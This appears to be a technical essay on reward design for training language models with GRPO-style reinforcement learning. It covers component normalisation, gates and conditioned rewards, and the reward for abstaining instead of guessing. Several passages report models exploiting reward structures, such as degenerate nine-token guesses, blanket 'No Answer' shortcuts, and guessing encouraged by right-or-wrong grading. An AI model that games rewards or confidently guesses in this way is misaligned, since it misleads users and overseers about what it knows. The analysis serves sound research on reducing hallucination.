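The example in *GDPO* has two rollouts and two components, each scored 0 or 1. If the rollouts total 0 and 1, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If they total 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better rollout has now satisfied both components. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by n would give ±1 and ±2.)

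GDPO also restores the effect of the format weight in the group of four wrong answers. With a weight of 0.1, the advantages before the final rescaling are +0.058 and −0.173, and with a weight of 1.0 they are ten times larger. A small format weight therefore keeps the format signal small relative to the correctness signal from other prompts.

Separate normalisation doesn't break every tie, however. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so each totals 1. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages, but by their formula the advantages are zero if the weights are equal, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites.

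GDPO can also reverse a ranking that was correct under the raw weighted sum. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format 0.6, so every correct answer has a higher sum than every wrong one. Of 16 rollouts, eight are correct and eight are wrong, and the only one with broken format is correct. Correct and wrong answers get normalised scores of 1 and −1. Valid format gets 0.26, but broken format gets −3.87 because it is so rare in this group. The correct response with broken format therefore totals 1 − 0.6 × 3.87, or −1.32. A wrong response in valid format totals −1 + 0.6 × 0.26, or −0.84, so GDPO ranks it higher.

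The dominance condition therefore offers no protection once each component is normalised separately. Girgis and colleagues, who favour separate normalisation, acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Anyone judging a published recipe needs to know its order of operations as well as its weights.

By the same arithmetic, a component that is perfect for every rollout cancels under ordinary GRPO. If one rollout in 16 still breaks the format, normalising each component separately makes that failure count for more. This weakens one argument for separate normalisation. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, independently proposed the method because the format score is nearly perfect early in training and then, in their view, dominates the total.

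### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose an external function and fill in its parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples with four rollouts per question. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
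|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division helped Wang's agents, but here it left the model unable to produce the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The effective-weight formula suggests a more specific explanation. Correctness has six times the range of format, so format has little influence unless correctness hardly varies within a group. In such groups the division scales the format score up, and without it the model gets little training signal to learn the format.

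If that explanation is right, the two experiments are consistent. The division strengthens whichever small component still varies when the task score doesn't. In the tool-calling test, that component was something the developers wanted the model to learn, and in Wang's test it was a distraction.

GDPO's gain over ordinary GRPO in tool calling was modest, and smaller still on a 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%. In a coding test with three reward components, GDPO matched GRPO's pass rate on most benchmarks and reduced both overlong responses and programs that failed to run. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to graded scores for precision, coverage and language in *BalCapRL*, a method for training image-captioning models. They also report better results than with ordinary GRPO.

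Other developers had less success. *What Broke & Why* describes four attempts to use GDPO with a gated reward of five components, including answer quality, grounding in sources and cost. The book concludes that the method was wrong for that setting. In two of Wang's runs, a GDPO-style version avoided collapse but solved only 27.9% and 32.1% of the games, against 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines. Separate normalisation scaled the bonus scores to the same fixed spread even when they barely differed.

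Separate normalisation also doesn't make one component more important than another. Liu and colleagues examined that problem by training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level maths problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned 1, and a response of up to 4,000 tokens earned another 1. They then lowered the length weight while the correctness weight stayed at 1. In a further set of runs they paid the length score only when the answer was correct. These are the results on AIME:

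| Length weight | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: over limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO, conditioned: over limit | GDPO, conditioned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 53.8% | 32.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 54.7% | 32.8% | 57.7% |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and a clear change came only at 0.25. Normalisation cancelling the weights can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising and was almost as insensitive as GRPO. Liu and colleagues point to the difference in difficulty between the length and correctness goals. Keeping a response short is easy, so the model earned nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. Once almost every response is short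 enough, the length score is nearly constant, so changing its weight has little effect.

Conditioning the length reward made a larger difference. At a weight of 1.0, it raised accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%. The untrained model scored 55.4%, so training reduced accuracy without the condition and improved it with the condition. But the condition also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model.

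The model attempted each 2024 AIME problem 16 times, but the test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points amounts to fewer than two more problems solved. The average over five maths benchmarks rose by less, from 68.8% to 70.4%. Under ordinary GRPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, while 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit.

Li and colleagues compared more methods in a much harsher test, with hard problems and a brevity limit of only 200 tokens. Their conditioned reward gives 0 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to a correct long one and 1 to a correct short one. These are the shares of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts:

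| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 20.2% | 21.3% |
| Equal sum without division | 17.4% | 21.2% |
| Separate normalisation | 15.1% | 21.7% |
| Payment only if correct and brief | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| Conditioned brevity | 45.3% | 58.1% |

Only the conditioned reward came close to training on correctness alone, and it shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one. The results also show that removing the division is not a general fix, because an equal sum gives brevity as much weight as correctness even before normalisation.

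In the programming version of the test, Li and colleagues rewarded programs for speed. The equal sum produced programs that were fast but wrong. The conditioned reward kept the accuracy of correctness-only training and made programs somewhat faster.

### Weights, gates, products and conditions

The methods differ in which failures they allow to earn something. Take correctness c and format f, each scored 0 or 1, and suppose that the verifier can read the answer even when the format is broken:

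| Reward | Correct, valid | Correct, broken | Wrong, valid | Wrong, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: c + 0.1f | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gate on format | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product: c × f | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditioned format score: c + 0.1cf | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger correctness weight is the simplest option. If it satisfies the dominance condition, every correct answer in a group ranks above every wrong one under ordinary GRPO. However, the larger weight doesn't control how strongly the minor component counts on prompts where every answer is wrong, and it doesn't stop easy guesses from getting a higher average reward than careful work.

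With a conditioned reward, the minor component can't raise the total of a wrong answer, but the model also learns nothing about that component from its failures. If all four answers are wrong, all four totals are 0 and there is no update. Conditioning works well for brevity, which has little value without a correct answer. It works less well for format, because a model that solves few problems would rarely get any reward for learning the layout.

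*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, adds up the parts of its reward but counts the score for reasoning steps only if the final answer is correct. Format has a weight of 0.10, a correct answer 0.25, and agreement with reference reasoning steps 0.75, and there is a small bonus for consistency. If each score lies between 0 and 1, a lucky answer with no matching steps earns far less than a well-reasoned one, but still more than any wrong answer. The disadvantage is that a solution whose only error is in the last line earns no more than nonsense in the same format.

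A product gives a reward only when every component is satisfied. It has the same drawback as a conditioned reward on wrong answers, and it also gives zero to a correct answer that misses the minor target. In the brevity test, the rule that rewarded only correct and brief responses gave a long correct solution 0, the same as a wrong guess. Before training, only 0.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both correct and brief. After training, the model gave bare guesses about nine tokens long, which were occasionally right.

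Multiplying the main score by a length factor is more useful when the main score is graded than when it is 0 or 1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that with a correctness score of 0 or 1, the product has the same effect as a gate that applies the length reward only when the answer is correct. When the main score is continuous, a gate needs a threshold, and a tiny change in quality can switch the length term on or off. In that paper's experiments, gates with several different thresholds performed worse than the product and made responses too short. The product matched the task reward of ordinary GRPO while reducing length in a controlled way.

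A gate on format gives the minimum reward to any response outside the required layout. This matters when the verifier can't read an answer in any other layout. But it also means that a correct answer in the wrong format gets no more reward than nonsense.

A strict gate can also leave a model with too little to learn from. The tool-calling model above started with about 5% of its responses in the correct format. At that rate, roughly 82% of groups of four would contain no valid response, so every total would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Teaching the format by imitation first helps, as does gating only one component. In *BalCapRL*, for example, a caption that is much longer or shorter than the reference loses its score for language quality but keeps its scores for precision and coverage.

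Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, use a gate to train models to reason in languages other than English. A response must have the required format, stay in the target language and avoid repeating itself. A correct response that meets all three conditions earns 1, a wrong one that meets them earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. When the target language is Korean, a correct answer with reasoning in English therefore earns less than a wrong answer with reasoning in Korean that meets the other two conditions. This ranking is deliberate, since the training is meant to make the model reason in Korean.

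A small bonus, the softer alternative to a gate, can fail. In the R3S experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on correctness plus a bonus of 0.1 for using the target language answered 38.9% of the Korean maths problems correctly, but none of those answers came with Korean reasoning. The full R3S method reached 26.2%, all in Korean. On two other models, the same bonus kept the output in the target language 99.9% of the time. R3S also adds translation training and hints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

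Like the format weight in the first example, the 0.1 for a valid wrong answer would produce full-size advantages whenever every response was wrong. R3S avoids this in its target-language training. If all six responses to a question are wrong, the training program adds the beginning of a correct English solution as a hint and samples six more. If those are all wrong too, it discards the question for that step.

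A gate can penalise abstention as a format error. Suppose the gate accepts only a number in the answer box. A model that writes "I don't know" then fails the gate and earns 0, while an invented number passes and earns 0.1, much as under Magistral's gate. To prevent this, the designer has to make the gate accept "I don't know" in the answer box and tell the model that this answer is allowed. The verifier must also treat those words as an abstention, or it will score them as a wrong answer.

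## Setting the price of a wrong answer against an abstention

Once a verifier treats "I don't know" as a separate outcome, the designer has to choose a reward for it. That reward, together with the rewards for right and wrong answers, sets the break-even confidence, which is the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward.

### The break-even formula

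Let a correct answer earn c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, with c greater than w. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

pc + (1 − p)w = w + p(c − w)

An abstention earns a in every case. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The right-hand side measures how far the reward for abstaining is along the range from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one. The break-even is 0 if "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, and 0.5 if it earns a reward halfway between the two.

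| Correct, abstain, wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, −3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, −9 | 0.9 |
| Logic-RL with valid tags: 3, −1, −0.5 | −0.14 |

With 1/0/0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The value for Logic-RL is negative because that reward ranks an abstention below a wrong answer.

A designer can also choose a target confidence t and solve for the abstention reward, a = w + t(c − w). To give Logic-RL a break-even confidence of 0.5, a well-formatted "I don't know" would have to receive a total reward of 1.25 instead of −1.

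If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the probability of being correct is λ/(1 + λ). Setting this break-even probability to t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5, 9 for t = 0.9 and 99 for t = 0.99.

In training, p is the fraction of the model's answers to a prompt that are right, and the model never has to state it. In the Tordesillas example, the model abstained once, gave two wrong dates and guessed 1494 correctly by luck. The equal-weight reward discouraged "I don't know" as much as the wrong dates. With 1/0/−1, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and 1, in that order, and the GRPO advantages are +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and +1.51. One answer in three was right, which is below the break-even of 0.5, so the three answers average −0.10 while the abstention gets +0.30. The lucky guess still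 has the largest advantage, and only the average over many rollouts favours abstaining.

### Exams and classifiers

Examiners faced the same problem long before language models. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring schemes from education to language models, traces the plain count of right answers to 1916 and describes negative marking as a remedy for guessing. Under negative marking, a wrong answer on a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) points and a blank loses nothing. A blind guess then averages zero, and answering beats leaving a blank whenever the chance of being right is above 1/n. With four options that threshold is 0.25, so a student who can rule out one option should still guess.

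Statisticians call the same calculation the reject option, under which a classifier may decline a case, for instance so that a person can look at it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for declining, the formula gives a break-even of 1 − d. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

### The case against right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Pretraining produces some false statements even from error-free text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance on such questions. But if a benchmark gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever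 probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two models that have the same knowledge. Model A says when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on every benchmark that grades answers as right or wrong, so developers who compete on those benchmarks will prefer it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

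Their argument concerns evaluations, but the arithmetic applies at least as strongly to a training reward, which changes the model directly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They list penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but their formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3 for the middle target. If a reward uses the printed penalty of 2, answering breaks even at a confidence of two thirds instead of 0.75.

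Moon describes a 2026 version of the proposal that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. These scores are the earlier ones multiplied by 1 − t and then increased by t, so the break-even point is the same.

Unlike older error penalties, the proposal states the threshold in the prompt. It also changes the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. When the penalty is hidden, its size affects which model scores best, with larger penalties favoring models that abstain more often. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can in principle be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and an auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

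The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instructs models to answer only if confident and tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The instruction ranks the two outcomes but doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers.

A mild penalty may also have little effect. When *Check The Scoreboard* graded 31 language models with negative marking, their ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy, which is unsurprising with break-evens of 1/n.

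### Who decides what an error costs

One could object that no single penalty is right, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty based on real harm would vary with the problem, the application and the users. But they argue that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if somebody picked the number arbitrarily or at random.

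That is a good reply for a benchmark, but it helps less with a training reward. The developer still has to choose a number or a range of numbers, and the model will keep the resulting behavior when it is deployed.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, accept that the right penalty depends on use and make it adjustable. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to break-even confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.99. The penalty is meant to cover both the harm from an error and the effort of checking answers. They train a separate model for each value, partly because a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

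λ is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. Someone who needs at least three correct answers to make up for one wrong answer has chosen λ = 3. I can't see a way to avoid this choice, since leaving abstention out of the reward amounts to choosing λ = 0.

### Models that can't judge their own odds

A threshold is only useful if the model can roughly estimate its own p and acts on that estimate. Tests with stated penalties suggest that models do both poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading 2025 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

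Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to state their confidence as well. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. They then applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini-3-Flash rose from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano from −0.688 to −0.004.

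The scores support a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. All ten models stayed below zero even with the rule applied, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Gemini-3-Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on questions it mostly got wrong, so its confidence estimates were a large part of the problem.

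Other evidence does link confidence to abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Moon reports that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, was a cause of it. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%, so it was not applying that threshold.

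In Moon's experiments on 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold rule.

One option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, corrected those estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only answers whose corrected estimate was above t. At t = 0.5, this kept 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. But the correction didn't always transfer between datasets. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at t = 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining.

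The other reply is to train with the penalty instead of only stating it. The reward then depends on how often the model's answers succeed, so the model doesn't need an explicit estimate of p. To carry the behaviour over to new questions, it still needs some internal signal that separates questions it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. We also have to measure how close the trained model comes to the target set by the penalty.

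### How a format bonus moves the threshold

The break-even depends on the total reward, so other components can shift it without anyone touching the penalty. Suppose an answer can earn a bonus b that an abstention can't. The break-even becomes

(a − w − b) / (c − w)

which is lower than before by b/(c − w). Here is a reward of 1/0/−1 with a format bonus of 0.5:

| Responses that can earn the bonus | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even |
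|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Boxed answers only | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Boxed answers and boxed abstentions | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct answers only | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

If only a boxed answer can earn the bonus, a designer who meant to discourage guesses with less than a 50% chance of being right has discouraged only those below 25%. A bonus of 1 would lower that threshold to 0, so the penalty would no longer discourage any guess.

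When abstentions can also receive the bonus, it cancels out of the comparison only if the model formats answers and abstentions equally well. If it boxes 90% of its answers but only 50% of its abstentions, the answers receive 0.2 more on average and the break-even falls to 0.4. A model trained on few examples of a boxed "I don't know" could easily start with such a gap.

The scale of the reward also matters here. Rewards of 1/0/−9 and 1/0.9/0 for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer both have a break-even confidence of 0.9. A format bonus of 0.5 for answers only lowers the break-even to 0.85 under the first scheme and to 0.4 under the second, because the bonus is a much larger share of a range of 1 than of a range of 10. A designer who switches from the 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring to the 2026 version should therefore rescale every other component.

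Mohamadi and colleagues avoid the problem by putting "I don't know" inside the same answer tags as a solution. Their format penalty of 0.5λ applies equally to malformed answers and malformed abstentions, so it doesn't favour either. It grows in proportion to the error penalty but disappears at λ = 0.

These thresholds hold for the raw sum. If the training program normalises each component separately, the break-even varies from prompt to prompt.

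### Questions that have no answer

"I don't know" and "there is no answer" are different responses. When a model can't recall a birthday that is on record somewhere, abstaining is neither right nor wrong, and it earns whatever reward the designer chose. When a question has no answer, "No Answer" is correct, and a verifier can check it against a label. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the hallucination paper, relies on both ideas. It says that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

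In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about facts that change over time. One question was who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom the dataset lists as her husband from 1968 to 1974.

Their reward for an answer adds an exact-match score of 0 or 1 to ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that also runs from 0 to 1:

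| Response | An answer exists | No answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| "No Answer" | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer | 2.0 | – |
| Wrong answer | Word overlap only | 0 |

A format reward of 0.5 is open to every response, including "No Answer", so it cancels.

Let u be the probability that no answer exists, and suppose the model would answer correctly if one does. "No Answer" then earns u on average, and answering earns 2(1 − u). The model should abstain only when u > 2(1 − u), or u > 2/3. Even at a 60% chance that no answer exists, answering earns more on average. If a correct "No Answer" earned 2.0, the threshold for abstaining would fall to 1/2.

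A less certain model should abstain sooner. Let q be the probability that the model answers correctly when an answer exists. Ignoring word overlap, the limit is 2q/(1 + 2q), which is one half for q = 0.5 and one sixth for q = 0.1.

But if the model detects that an answer exists and can't produce it, "No Answer" earns 0, and any guess that shares a word with the reference earns more. The recipe can train a model to detect that an answer is missing, but it doesn't reward abstaining when the model can't produce an answer that exists. A designer who wants both behaviours needs "I don't know" as a third kind of response, with its own reward.

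The mix of questions matters as much as the rewards. In the original training data, 12.4% of the questions had no answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it recognised 123 of 322 unanswerable test questions and wrongly replied "No Answer" to 228 answerable ones. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model gave "No Answer" to everything. Its exact-match score fell from 43.41% to 11.24%, the share of test questions that have no answer.

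They describe abstaining as a shortcut that is easier to learn than answering, and the rewards are consistent with this. On the balanced data, a constant "No Answer" earns 0.5 per question. Always answering beats that only if the answers average more than 1.0 out of 2.0 on answerable questions. Judging by its test scores, the model trained on the original mix only reached about that level by the end of training, and presumably earned less at the start. With 12.4% unanswerable questions, a constant "No Answer" earns only 0.124 per question, so there was little incentive to abstain every time.

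The skill did not carry over to other material either. On SQuAD, a reading test that does not focus on dates, the untrained model recognised 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions, but it also rejected 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier temporal questions, it recognised 11 of the 1,531.

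## What happened when models were trained with abstention rewards

Training on correctness alone makes language models abstain less, and rewarding "I don't know" separately usually reverses that. The break-even formula predicts the direction of the change fairly well, but not its size. In one experiment, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.3 took a model from never abstaining to always abstaining.

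### Training on correctness alone

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned 0, although the prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of word problems that have no answer before training, and on 8% afterwards. The other models also abstained less after training.

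They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model had made by, for example, deleting a number needed for the solution. Only "I don't know" earned 1 on these problems, but it still earned 0 on ordinary problems, the same as a wrong answer.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy: standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
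|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, barely changed. On a harder competition set it fell by 3 to 10 points, though that set has only 40 problems. The smallest model did not learn to abstain until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

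Some of the lost accuracy may come from bad labels. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% of the alterations were faulty. If an altered problem still had an answer, a correct solution to it earned a reward of 0.

At a 50% share, a model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would do best by always abstaining, as Zhou and colleagues' model did on questions about changing facts. The models here didn't do this. Average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, so the models must have been able to tell the two kinds apart to a large extent. This may be because a model can discover a missing condition by working through a maths problem.

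The evidence on factual questions is weaker because the test included only unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But a model that abstained on all factual questions, answerable or not, would have scored 100%.

### Separating abstentions from errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used questions that have answers, many of which the model doesn't know. They trained two models with GRPO under two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is 0.5. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved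 documents.

These are averages over the four benchmarks, as percentages of questions answered correctly / abstained on / answered wrongly:

| Model | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, no retrieval | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 |
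| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 38.6 / 14.9 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 |

Without retrieval, Llama trained with the binary reward answered 36.7% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 63.3%. With the ternary reward, it answered 31.0% correctly, hallucinated on 20.5% and abstained on 48.5%. On net, the abstentions replaced 5.7 points of correct answers and 42.8 points of wrong ones, so about 12% of the replaced answers were correct, well below the break-even of 50%.

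The binary reward removes abstention because of how GRPO compares rollouts. Here is the advantage of a single abstention in a group of four:

| The other three rollouts | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 wrong, 1 correct | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 1 wrong, 2 correct | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 3 correct | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. If no answer in the group is correct, the abstention gets the same reward as the wrong answers, so its advantage is zero. If any answer is correct, training discourages the abstention. Abstentions can therefore only become rarer, and in the experiment they quickly fell to almost zero. Under the ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage when wrong answers in the group outnumber correct ones.

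Wei and colleagues say that every group containing both an abstention and a correct answer penalises abstaining. The second row is a counterexample, since the abstention gains there despite the correct answer. They did find that abstention fell during training in such groups taken together.

The main measure is a truthfulness score, which is accuracy minus the hallucination rate. It uses the same weights as the ternary reward, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage. Accuracy and hallucination rate are more informative separately, because they show how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be for the ternary model to be the better choice. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the ternary model is better once a wrong answer loses more than 0.13 points for Llama without retrieval, and more than 0.29 in the least favourable of the four settings. Few people would set the penalty lower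 than that, except perhaps when answers are very easy to check.

The trained models still answered hard questions too often. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Llama without retrieval answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly. Its average reward was negative, so always abstaining would have given it a higher reward. The average reward on MuSiQue was also negative in the other three settings.

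### Changing the price

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama with retrieval, testing on CRAG:

| Abstention reward | Break-even | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

This is a rough test of the formula. Raising the break-even from 0.25 to 0.5 should remove answers that are right between 25% and 50% of the time. In net terms, 13% of the removed answers were right. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 should remove answers that are right 50% to 75% of the time, and 63% were right, again in net terms. Llama dropped its least accurate answers first, as the formula predicts.

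Wei and colleagues recommend an abstention reward of 0 because the model trained with it gets the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so the comparison favours the model trained with the same value. If the score counted an abstention as 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a similar sweep on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The results are again correct / abstained / wrong, in per cent:

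| Abstention reward | Break-even | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

In the first row, neither model abstained, as the formula predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing at a break-even of 0.25.

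Granite's sudden switch is close to what we would expect from a model whose confidence was the same on every question. Such a model would answer everything while the break-even was below its average accuracy and abstain on everything once it was above. Granite's average on these questions is a little under half. Qwen changed more gradually, which suggests that its confidence separated easy questions from hard ones better. How steeply abstention rises with the break-even therefore depends on how well a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise from the small sample.

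Mohamadi and colleagues tested a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, keeping the abstention reward at 0 and varying the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, the same kind as in Logic-RL. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell below 1%.

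The trade-off was less favourable on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems and answered only about 63% correctly. Roughly three quarters of the answers it withheld would have been right. Abstaining was still the better choice under this reward, because with a penalty of 10, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 0.91.

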